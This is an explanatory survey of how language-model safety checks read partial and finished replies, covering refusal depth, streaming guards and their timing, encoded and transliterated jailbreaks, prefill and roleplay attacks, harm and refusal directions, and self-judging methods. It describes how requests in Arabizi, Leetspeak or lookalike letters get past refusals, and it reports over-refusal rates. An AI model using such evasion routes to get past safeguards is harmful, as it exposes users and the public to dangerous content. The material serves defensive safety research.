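# Language models reading their own output as a late safety check

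## How a reply is written and where it can be checked

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and a chat model is one that its developer has trained further to answer requests in conversation. Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. The first few words of a reply usually determine whether the model refuses or answers, and at that point it has only the request to go on. This works well enough when the request is plainly worded, but less well when somebody has disguised it or when an innocent question leads to an answer that drifts into dangerous detail, because the harm may then become clear only in the reply. Companies and research groups have therefore added later checks that use the reply itself, whether partly written or finished. These are output-side checks, while a safety decision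 based only on the request is a prompt-side check.

### Writing one token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. To begin a reply, the model uses the request to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until it picks a token that ends the reply. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) express this as token t_i depending on the prompt P and all earlier tokens, t_1 to t_(i−1). In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, a program receives a joke piece by piece: "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust", "atoms". When the model picked "atoms", its input contained the request and the four previous words.

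In one sense, a chat model always reads its own output, because each new token depends on the tokens already written as well as on the request. The model uses this computation to choose the next token. Training determines whether the computation also produces a judgement about safety and whether that judgement affects the choice.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce next-token probabilities. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which can carry information about text the model has not yet written. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that candidate rhyme words were active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet. Diffusion language models, the subject of *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), fill in a reply over repeated rounds of denoising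 instead of writing it from left to right.

### Why refusals come first

Refusal training starts from a base model, which only continues text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model harmful requests paired with written refusals and adjust it until such refusals become probable. In preference training, they reward the replies that raters or a scoring model prefer. Neither method specifies where in a reply the refusal should go, but it nearly always comes at the start. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests.

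Qi and colleagues trace the lack of late refusals to the training material. People who write example refusals do not write half of a harmful answer and then stop, so the model has no late refusals to imitate. Preference training with a reward has a similar gap, because the reward applies to replies that the model produces. Once the model opens almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it produces few replies with harmful openings for training to penalise.

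Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation that would hold even for very long example refusals. After an opening such as "I cannot help with", the base model already continues the refusal with fair confidence, and training changes little where the prediction is already right. Suppose that beyond some position the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the next-token distribution, which measures how strongly a change in the model's parameters would shift it, is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that limits how fast the model's raw scores can change. As ε shrinks, training has less effect on late tokens, and nearly all of its effect falls on the first few. The theorem describes an idealised case, because real text is less predictable. Measurements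 in two Llama models support the general tendency, since the probability climbed steeply after the opening tokens. However, Lyu and colleagues have to argue that values around 0.5 count as high in open-ended writing, and at 0.5 the bound is too loose to constrain anything.

Ordinary refusal is therefore close to a prompt-side check, since no reply exists when the model picks its first token. A prefill shows what this leaves open. It is text that somebody places at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues as if it had written it, and it carries the reply past the point where the refusal would have come. (Engineers use the same word for the stage at which a model processes the request, before it writes anything.)

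### Four places for a check

The earliest point at which a check can run is on the request. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents its Azure OpenAI service, describes classifiers that run on both the prompt and the reply. If they block the prompt, the developer gets an error and no reply. Checking the request stops harmful output before the user sees any of it, but the check has to predict what the model would write. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. An obfuscated request, one that keeps its meaning while its surface form changes, for instance through another script or an encoding, is also hard to catch here, because the harm is in the request but in a form the check may not recognise.

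A check can also run inside the model, on its hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Developers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, which takes very little computation compared with running the model. The system in *PGuard* (2026) assesses the text up to the current token in the same pass that predicts the next one. It can also assess the request before the reply starts, so a check on hidden states may be prompt-side or output-side depending on when it runs. The choice of token position and layer also matters. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a much clearer signal at the assistant header, the formatting tokens that mark where the model's turn begins, than at the last token of the reply. *ADTGuard*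 (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a check tied to one layer may miss evidence at others. Customers who only receive text can't run such checks, because they require access to the model's internals.

A check on the partial reply examines the text itself while the model is still writing. It can run at every token, at the end of every sentence or after a fixed number of tokens, and it can stop the reply midway, but it cannot take the ending into account. OpenAI warns developers that partial replies may be harder to evaluate for this reason, and its own moderation scores arrive only once the full output is available.

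That last arrangement, a check on the finished reply, gives the classifier the full context. Many moderation classifiers were trained on complete texts and work best on them. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty with this approach. A product can hold the text back until the check is done, or it can show the text first, in which case the user may read something unsafe before the check is done.

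Products run checks at more than one of these places. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who use Claude, lists three outcomes that a program has to handle separately. Input that fails validation produces an error code. A refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier intervenes during the reply, the text breaks off and the program receives a "refusal" marker, though the response otherwise counts as successful.

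Checks also differ in which model does them. In a self-check, the judgement comes from the model that wrote the reply, or from its internal states. A guard model is a separate model trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Because a guard model needs only the text, it can be used with different chat models, whereas a probe of internal states is specific to the model it was trained on. But a small guard model may fail to understand an encoding that the larger chat model handles easily. The two kinds of check are combined in one configuration of *PGuard*, where an internal check that takes little compute covers all traffic and passes only flagged content to a separate guard model, which reasons about it at more length.

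### Recognising harm and acting on it

A correct verdict has no effect unless something acts on it. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming guard as one that outputs both a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block) at each token. Lenin and colleagues leave the action to the surrounding application, which may stop the reply, replace the rest of it with something safe, or let it finish and send it for review. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the default is to send the reply unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data.

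The same gap is harder to see inside a single model. Understanding a request, recognising it as harmful and refusing it are separate steps, and a model can complete one without taking the next. When models in the experiments of *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) could recover the meaning of a harmful request written in an unusual script, they still failed to refuse it 82% of the time. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) finds that a model's internal signals for harm and refusal can vary separately, so a stronger harm signal doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites several other studies that separate the two.

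In one case study, a disguised request led Claude 3.5 Haiku to start writing dangerous instructions. Anthropic found that the model had detected the danger well before it changed course, but features that favour grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and the model refused only in the next one. This is a single case, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Still, it suggests that an outside check that can interrupt a reply has an advantage over a model that must first finish its sentence.

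### How late a check fires

How late a check fires is measured from the onset, which Lenin and colleagues define as the first character of the earliest span that makes a reply unsafe. If a reply restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins, even if the reply opens with "I can't help with that". The recognition delay is the number of tokens between the onset and the moment the check fires. It is negative if the check fires before the onset, which some guards are designed to do. The guard built by Kavumba and colleagues estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a text would be, so it can fire before any harmful text appears.

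In practice, the exact point where harm begins is often unclear. The benchmark that Kavumba and colleagues used to test timing marks the sentence in which harm begins but not the token, and they count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. A guard can therefore be counted as on time even if the user has already seen most of a harmful sentence.

Timing matters most with streaming, where the product shows the reply while the model is still writing it. Any classifier can flag something safe or miss something harmful, but Lenin and colleagues point out that streaming adds two more errors. The guard can flag the beginning of a reply that would have stayed safe, or it can flag a harmful reply after the user has already seen the harm. Their example is a reply that starts "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which might go on as a refusal, a textbook overview or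 a working procedure. A guard that stops the reply here will sometimes cut off a chemistry lesson, but one that waits until the reply is clearly harmful may let the procedure through. Refusing or cutting off an acceptable reply is called over-refusal. *FreoStream* also attributes over-refusal on sensitive but harmless material to the guard's lack of access to the tokens that the model has yet to write.

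Suppose a reply is 400 tokens long, harm begins at token 60, and a guard checks the text every 100 tokens. The guard fires at token 100, a recognition delay of 40 tokens, so a user who sees the reply as it streams has already seen about 40 harmful tokens. If the product holds back the whole reply until it passes the check, the user sees none of them. But at 50 tokens a second, the model takes 8 seconds to write 400 tokens, so a user with an ordinary question would also wait 8 seconds to see the first word of a reply that long.

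More generally, if checks run every k tokens and the onset is at token o, the shortest possible delay is k⌈o/k⌉ − o, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This delay ranges from 0 to k − 1, and over many replies with scattered onsets it averages roughly half of k, or 50 tokens in this case. These figures assume that the guard fires at its first opportunity. At token 100, less than half of the text is harmful, and if the guard doesn't fire until token 200, the user has seen about 140 harmful tokens.

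A middle option is to hold back one piece of the reply at a time. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence while the model keeps writing and releases only those that pass. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can choose between. The default mode scans each piece before sending it. The faster mode sends pieces immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem. For the 400-token reply, ignoring the time the check takes, the arrangements compare as follows.

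| Arrangement | Wait for the first word | Harmful tokens the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Show text at once, check every 100 tokens | Almost none | About 40 |
| Hold back each 100-token piece until it passes | 2 seconds | None |
| Hold back the whole reply until it passes | 8 seconds | None |

The "none" in the middle row is less secure than the one in the row below it, because the guard has to judge the first piece with only about 40 harmful tokens as evidence, and a mistake releases them. When it checks the whole reply, it has about 340. Developers also don't always hold text back. The default settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* check pieces of 200 tokens, carry over 50 tokens between pieces for continuity, and send the text to the user before checking it. With those settings, the user would see about 140 harmful tokens of the same reply before the guard had checked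 any of it.

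## Rewritten requests whose meaning the model can recover but does not use

A chat model that refuses a harmful request in ordinary spelling may fail to refuse it after someone rewrites it in another script or encodes it. The model may understand the rewritten text but have safety training that does not cover it, or it may not understand the text. In the first case, it may write a harmful answer, which a late check on the output could catch. In the second, it will probably write something irrelevant, so the missing refusal does little damage.

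### Two explanations for a missing refusal

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training generalises less widely than ability, a problem they called mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more varied text than its safety training, so the model learns skills that no example refusal covers. One such skill is following instructions written in Base64, an encoding that represents data as ordinary letters and digits.

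Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to several models and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which included off-topic replies and replies from a model that had not understood. When both request and reply were in the encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and refused the rest. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not follow the encoding. When only the request was encoded and the reply was in plain text, GPT-4 answered 9%. They took this difference as a sign that the words a model has already written affect whether it refuses. A disguised reply can also get past an outside check, a problem that Anthropic had to address in its Constitutional Classifiers.

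Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, since safety training has to cover every new ability. They also argued that a safety mechanism has to be about as capable as the model it protects.

The rival explanation is that a model that replies unclearly may not have understood the request. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested models that accept both text and images in 12 languages. Two of them, PALO and PARROT, learned most of their languages late, from instruction examples. They gave fewer unsafe answers in the languages they handled poorly, but they rarely refused in those languages either. They had missed the harmful instruction, a result Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual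 data at every stage of training, kept refusing across languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text. Qwen3 32B had a comprehension rate of 99% in English and 8% in Yoruba, so a low rate of harmful answers in Yoruba is weak evidence about its safety training.

Both problems can occur in the same models. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested nine models on spoken requests, either in one language or in a mixture of two. Mixing languages hurt comprehension. The models complied with 55.7% of harmless requests, down from 70.9%, and deflected 16.7%, up from 4.6%. Harmful answers rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, although poor comprehension alone should have made them rarer. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested five models on slurs. The models understood 97% of the English slurs and 89% of the matching Bangla ones, yet they reproduced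 the offensive word in 92.8% of cases in both languages.

### Measuring comprehension without a reply

A refusal is usually good evidence that the model understood the request. But a study of whether models refuse the requests they understand is partly circular if it counts refusals as evidence of understanding. *Recoverable but Unused*, a November 2026 paper by the independent researcher Ruqiya Bin Safi, avoids this problem with two tests in which the model never replies to the request.

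Bin Safi used ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The material was 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, each in six written forms. These make up three pairs:

- Arabic, and Arabizi, the informal spelling in Latin letters and digits that many Arabic speakers use online.
- Hindi in its own Devanagari script, and in ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing it in Latin letters.
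- English, and Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits.

Each pair rules out a different explanation for a model's failure. Arabizi has no standard spelling, so a model might fail on it because its training data contained too little of it. ITRANS follows a defined mapping, so the correct conversion is always known. Leetspeak is still English, so a model that handles standard English but not Leetspeak can't be failing because it doesn't know the language.

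One of the tests is multiple choice. The model sees a rewritten request and four possible meanings in ordinary script, similar in wording and length. Bin Safi reads the probability the model gives to each of the four answer letters instead of letting it write an answer. Small models tend to favour particular letters, so every question appears four times, with the correct option in each position once. Guessing would score 25%. As a control, one version of the question includes an exact copy of the text as an option, and Bin Safi discards the result for any model that finds the copy 90% of the time or less. Twelve of 18 combinations of model and rewriting passed this control.

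The clearest case is Qwen3-4B, which identified the meaning of Arabizi requests in 78.5% of trials but refused only 5% of the requests, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic. In all twelve valid combinations, the model identified the meaning more often than it gave a relevant response, either a refusal or an answer, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points.

Because Arabizi imitates the sound of Arabic, a model might match letters without understanding the words, so Bin Safi repeated the test with the options in English. The five models in this version scored between 47.0% and 75.5%, with Qwen3-4B at 56.5%. The scores were lower than before, but each was still well above guessing and above that model's rate of relevant replies.

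In the other test, the model converts ITRANS back into Devanagari, and a program compares the result with the known text. Five of six models converted more than 97% of the requests, by a lenient standard that counts any conversion with a character similarity of at least 0.5. A model can also convert the letters without understanding the request, so the multiple-choice scores are better evidence of understanding.

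Those scores establish that the model can recover the meaning when the prompt calls for it. They don't establish that it has done so by the time it starts a normal reply, because choosing among four meanings is easier than finding one unaided. The model was only somewhat more likely to refuse a request if it recovered the meaning (18.0%) than if it did not (8.1%).

### What the models wrote instead of refusing

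Most of the lost refusals were replaced by off-topic replies. On average across the ten models, 64.2% of replies to Arabizi requests were off topic, compared with 57.5% for ITRANS and 51.8% for Leetspeak. The figure never exceeded 1.4% for the ordinary scripts. Only 5.0% of the Arabizi replies addressed the request, and many of those were harmless, such as a safety warning about explosives.

A second model then judged all 548 on-topic replies for specific, usable harmful content and found it in 116, or 1.0% of the 12,000 replies in the experiment. Half of the 12,000 were replies to rewritten requests and half to requests in ordinary script. About 50 of the harmful replies were to rewritten requests, according to Bin Safi's per-model figures, leaving about 66 to requests in ordinary script. Rewriting cut the average refusal rate from about 95% to 35% but did not increase the number of harmful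 replies.

Saying that such requests "get through" to these models is therefore misleading. Arabizi succeeds about 75% of the time if every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, but less than 1% of the time if the reply has to contain specific harmful content. The 96-token limit in the main experiment might have cut some replies off before the harmful part, but in a further set of 750 replies of up to 256 tokens, only 11 contained specific harm.

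Neither of the original explanations fits these results very well. If the models had understood the requests and only lacked the right safety training, they should have produced many more harmful answers, and if they could not understand the requests, they should have done badly on the multiple-choice test. Bin Safi interprets this to mean that the models can recover the meaning when asked for it but mostly fail to do so in an ordinary reply.

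### Decoding first and answering afterwards

If the missing step is recovering the meaning, making the model do it should bring the refusals back. Bin Safi tested this with five models and 50 harmful requests for each rewriting. In one turn, the model puts the request into ordinary script. It then receives its own version as a new request and responds to it. The procedure needs no retraining or second model.

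Refusals rose in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and rewriting, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The best result came from Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, where refusals rose from 34% to 86%. The model refused all the same requests in Devanagari, so decoding closed (86 − 34) / (100 − 34), or 79%, of the gap between ITRANS and Devanagari. Averaged over the five models, the results depended heavily on the rewriting.

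| Rewriting | Refused as rewritten | Refused after the model's own decoding | Refused in ordinary script |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| Leetspeak | 51% | 59% | 99% |
| Arabizi | 22% | 24% | 93% |

Refusal rates improved more where the models decoded requests better. Across the fifteen combinations, the share of the gap that closed correlated at 0.62 with the similarity between the model's version and the correct text. All five models improved on ITRANS, whose fixed rules make it easy to decode, but the average hardly changed on Arabizi, which is ambiguous. Qwen3-4B, the model with the striking gap between identifying and refusing Arabizi requests, went from three refusals in 50 to none. The worst case was Llama-3.2-3B on Leetspeak, which it decoded badly, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 42%. Bad decoding led to little harm, at least for Arabizi. A model that misread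 a dangerous word as a harmless phrase then answered the harmless phrase, and specific harm stayed between 0% and 2%. But deliberately making a request hard to decode would defeat the procedure.

If the model decodes the request before answering, it can recognize harm before the reply begins. It still has to read its own output, but that output is a plain version of the request. The model can then refuse at the start of the reply, as usual, though writing out the request takes extra time. *Any-Depth Alignment*, by contrast, relies on signs of harm that grow as the reply gets longer.

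### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A model's hidden states give some indication of why it can understand a harmful request and still not refuse it. Each hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers collect the states for many harmful and many harmless requests, average each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction from harmless to harmful. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the hidden state for a new request, the dot product h·v measures how far the request lies towards the harmful side. Researchers can test whether the direction affects what the model does by adding a multiple of v to h while the model runs, which is called steering.

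In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, though many researchers had assumed that the direction controlling refusal also represents harm. They looked at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. They had noticed that models sometimes stop refusing when those formatting tokens are missing, which suggested that the tokens play an important role.

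Cases where the model wrongly answers or refuses a request show what each position encodes. At the end of the instruction, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful, whatever the model did next. Harmful requests that it answered lay near harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused lay near harmless ones it answered. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped instead by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

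Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore described a user's request to the model, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

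This is fairly strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. It is less informative about the refusal direction, because "No" in this test is an answer to a question, not a refusal to help. The refusal direction may do little more than make negative or apologetic words more likely.

For some disguised or manipulative requests, the refusal signal fell while the harm signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, which checks whether the hidden state at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful group or the harmless one. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. It also kept working after the model was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Latent Guard is a prompt-side check because it needs none of the reply,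 although its designers suggest using it to cut the reply off. A more recent detector of this kind, SIREN, combines signals from several layers and can also run while the reply streams. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that SIREN outperformed open guard models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives reason to be careful with these results. It reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, and 59% of harmless requests that contained such words, despite low harm scores. In that model, refusal mainly followed harm, and much of the apparent separation between the two came from over-refusal. However, over-refusal can't explain why Zhao and colleagues' models answered harmful requests.

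A probe may also detect less than it seems to. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that a probe separated harmful from harmless text almost perfectly in a model that had barely begun training. At that stage the probe was probably just detecting particular words.

### How a harm signal fails to become a refusal

Several 2026 studies follow the harm signal from the request towards the reply. Roleplay is a useful case because the harmful request stays in plain words, so there's little doubt that the model can read it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They measured the difference between the two sets of hidden states at the request and at the assistant header, where the model's turn begins. They then scored this difference against the one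 measured without roleplay. A score near 1 means the difference is about as strong along the original direction as it was without roleplay, and a score near 0 means it has nearly disappeared.

When roleplay stopped the model from refusing, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the header. Chowdhury and colleagues call the link between these two points the "safety relay". Reversing roleplay's change at the header brought refusals back, so the weakening was at least part of the reason the model had stopped refusing.

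Translation has a comparable effect. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little training text, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. A harmfulness direction learned from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in those six. The direction is therefore unlikely to detect only particular words, since the words and often the script were different.

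Harmful requests scored lower in the six languages, though, and fewer reached the range in which the models normally refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction restored many but not all of the refusals. Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to build a classifier that adds the direction when a request looks harmful and removes it when it looks harmless. The difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

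The signal also has to pass through the model's layers. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless requests were easiest to separate in the middle layers. The change that accompanied a refusal was largest in the late layers and almost at a right angle to the harm direction. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested the role of later layers more directly, using models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One such version of Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 41.7% of requests in a difficult test set, compared with 8.3% for the full model. Running the skipped layers while the model read the request lowered the rate to 9.6%, but running them only while it wrote the reply lowered it only to 36.4%.

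By layer 16 of 32, a probe given one harmful and one harmless request would rank the harmful one higher about 95% of the time. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful requests, a probe at layer 20 classified the request as harmful and the model still gave a harmful answer. Li and Harris then switched single later layers on or off. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, restoring one turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one case, and 170 refusals stayed refusals. A later layer can therefore decide the outcome after a probe can detect the harm, but it seldom does so alone. Their system, SafeDepth, learns which layers to run for each token. It lowered the rate of harmful answers from 41.7% to 30.2%, still far above the full model's rate.

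### Refusals that do not depend on what the request means

Conversely, a model sometimes refuses a rewritten request for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Tests of encoded requests usually contain only harmful ones, so they can't distinguish a model that recognised the harm from one that refuses anything in strange characters. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (September 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues added harmless requests on the same themes. The encoding replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each received 100 requests of every kind.

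| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models refused encoded harmful requests at similar rates, but Llama-3.1-8B also refused 99% of the encoded harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on the content. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests the harm gap. Under the encoding, it fell from 82 percentage points to 0 for Llama and from 81 to 61 for Qwen2.5-7B, which still refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones.

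Encoded requests normally arrive inside a template that announces the encoding and asks the model to work with it. To separate the effect of the template from that of the unusual characters, Zhang and colleagues also sent ordinary text inside the same template. The template accounted for the loss in two of the four models, and the characters accounted for it in a third.

All four models could decode the lookalike letters fairly well when asked, so Llama's blanket refusals don't mean it couldn't read them. Mistral-7B could decode nothing in a second encoding, which uses mathematical bold letters, and it refused every request, harmful or harmless. A test with only harmful requests would have given it a perfect score. Under the same encoding, Llama refused only 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so the effect depends on the encoding as well as the model. In 2023, Wei and colleagues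 ran a harmless prompt alongside each of their attacks, but later studies of encoded requests mostly dropped this control.

If anything, these results strengthen Bin Safi's main finding. Bin Safi counted each refusal as a relevant response, so if some refusals were only reactions to odd spelling, the models used the meaning even less often than reported. The decode-then-answer result is more open to doubt, because that experiment compared refusals of harmful requests only, and decoding first might also increase refusals of harmless ones. This risk is probably modest, since the model answers a version in ordinary script, and Zhang and colleagues' models refused at most 16% of harmless requests in plain text.

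### Models that read rewritten text more fluently

Bin Safi's experiments cover three rewritings and no model above 27 billion parameters, and most people use much more capable models. The results suggest what greater fluency might change. Across the ten models, those that responded sensibly to harmless Arabizi more often also refused more of the harmful Arabizi requests, with a correlation of 0.96. Gemma-3-27B, the largest, refused 74% of the harmful requests but also had the highest rate of specific harm in Arabizi, at 4.0%, so better comprehension restored most of the refusals but also led to a few more harmful answers.

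Rewriting a request may also change how refusal works inside the model. Bin Safi took the refusal direction from requests in ordinary script and removed it while models processed rewritten requests they had previously refused. This eliminated all 17 of Gemma-2-9B's refusals in Arabizi, which it read only moderately well, but only 12 of its 41 in Leetspeak, which it read fluently. Llama-3.2-3B also read Leetspeak well and kept essentially all of its 46 refusals. When a model reads the rewritten text easily, refusal seems to depend on something this direction doesn't capture.

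Decoding the request first helps such models less, because they already read it. Safety training on more scripts and encodings becomes the more relevant remedy, as mismatched generalisation would predict. These models would also give fewer off-topic replies. When they failed to refuse, they would more often give a real answer, as GPT-4 did in 2023, and a check on the reply would have more harmful text to catch.

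## Asking the model to judge its own draft

A simple way to check a reply for harm is to give it back to the model that wrote it and ask whether it is harmful. This needs no extra training and can work even with a model that customers can reach only through a company's website or API. It relies on the model being able to recognise harm in text it should have refused to write.

### From a finished reply to a running check

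Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, put a finished reply in a short prompt that asked whether the text was harmful. A fresh copy of the model, which did not see the original request, answered yes or no. They tested this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each. GPT-3.5 classified its own replies correctly 99% of the time, and Llama 2 94.6%.

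Those figures come from prompts that put the question after the text. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless replies, including one about opening a spreadsheet, compared with 9% when the question came last. The model caught nearly all the harmful replies either way.

The Llama 2 test was fairly easy, because Phute and colleagues had hand-picked explicitly harmful replies. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with newer models and seven kinds of disguised or manipulated request. Counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, they found that the average attack success rate fell from 74% to 25% for Gemma 2, from 67% to 29% for Qwen2.5 and from 57% to 7% for Llama 3.1. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, also fell, from 69% to 50% for Gemma 2 and from 75% to 59% for Llama 3.1, probably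 because the judge mistook harmless answers for harmful ones.

A judge of finished replies can act only after the model has written the whole text. In *RAIN*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) had the model judge its text while writing it. Their system proposes several short continuations, has the model judge the result, then rewinds and explores others. The model judges by answering a multiple-choice question, where "harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. It answers twice, with the options swapped, in case it favours one letter.

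The value v of a piece is the average score of all the continuations tried from it. At each step the search picks the piece with the highest value of

v + c · p · √S / (1 + n),

where p is the probability the model gives the piece, n is how often the search has visited it, S is the total number of visits to it and its alternatives, and c is a constant. The first term favours pieces that have led to harmless text, and the second favours probable pieces that the search has neglected. After enough rounds, the system keeps the most-visited piece and moves on to the next.

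RAIN raised the share of harmless replies from LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97%, but generating them took about four times as long. RAIN also worked better on larger models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models judged harm correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while LLaMA-2 70B was correct 98% of the time. When Li and colleagues attacked Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, RAIN cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 19% in the 33-billion-parameter version but only from 86% to 72% in the smallest version.

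### Pausing every few tokens

Small models had become much better judges by October 2025, when Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, replaced the search with an occasional question. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, works as follows:

1. The model writes K tokens as usual.
2. The program inserts words to the effect of "the text so far is" and reads the probabilities the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
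3. If "harmless" is at least as probable, the program removes the inserted words and the model carries on.
4. If "harmful" is more probable, the program deletes everything after the last checkpoint that passed. The model then tries again from there, or the program supplies a safe reply.

The program only compares two numbers, so the model doesn't write out a verdict. The model in these experiments always picked the most probable token, so it would write the same text again unless something changed for the retry.

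Phan and colleagues set K to 32 after early trials. They later compared intervals of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens, measuring both the attack success rate and the time the model took to summarise ordinary chats. An interval of 16 gave the best balance. Very short intervals slowed writing too much, and long ones probably let harmful passages through between checks.

The computation a check needs depends on how much text the model rereads. If the model rereads the whole reply so far every K tokens, a reply of T tokens adds K + 2K + … + T = T(T + K)/(2K) tokens of reading, plus the inserted words. For a 512-token reply, the longest in the safety tests, this is 4,352 tokens at K = 32 and 8,448 at K = 16. Models read much faster than they write because they can process many tokens at once, but the amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the reply's length. A program could avoid most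 of this rereading by adding the question to the end of text the model has already processed.

Another way to save time is to make fewer checks. Phan and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from the model's hidden states how many checks a request needs. With this network, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 4,000 seconds to summarise a set of ordinary chats, and attacks using harmful requests with a prefill succeeded 8% of the time. With one check for every reply, the summaries took 4,822 seconds and the attacks succeeded 10% of the time.

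The largest improvements came on HExPHI, a set of harmful requests that Phan and colleagues used with harmful prefills. When the checks continued to the end of the reply, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 77.47% to 5.86%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 44.44% to 3.84% with eight checks, and slightly further with more. The table compares these results with those for requests disguised as a coding task or a language game.

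| Test | Model | No checks | One check | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HExPHI | Llama | 77.5% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| HExPHI | Qwen | 44.4% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Coding task | Llama | 96.4% | 92.3% | 60.5% |
| Coding task | Qwen | 93.3% | 67.6% | 30.2% |
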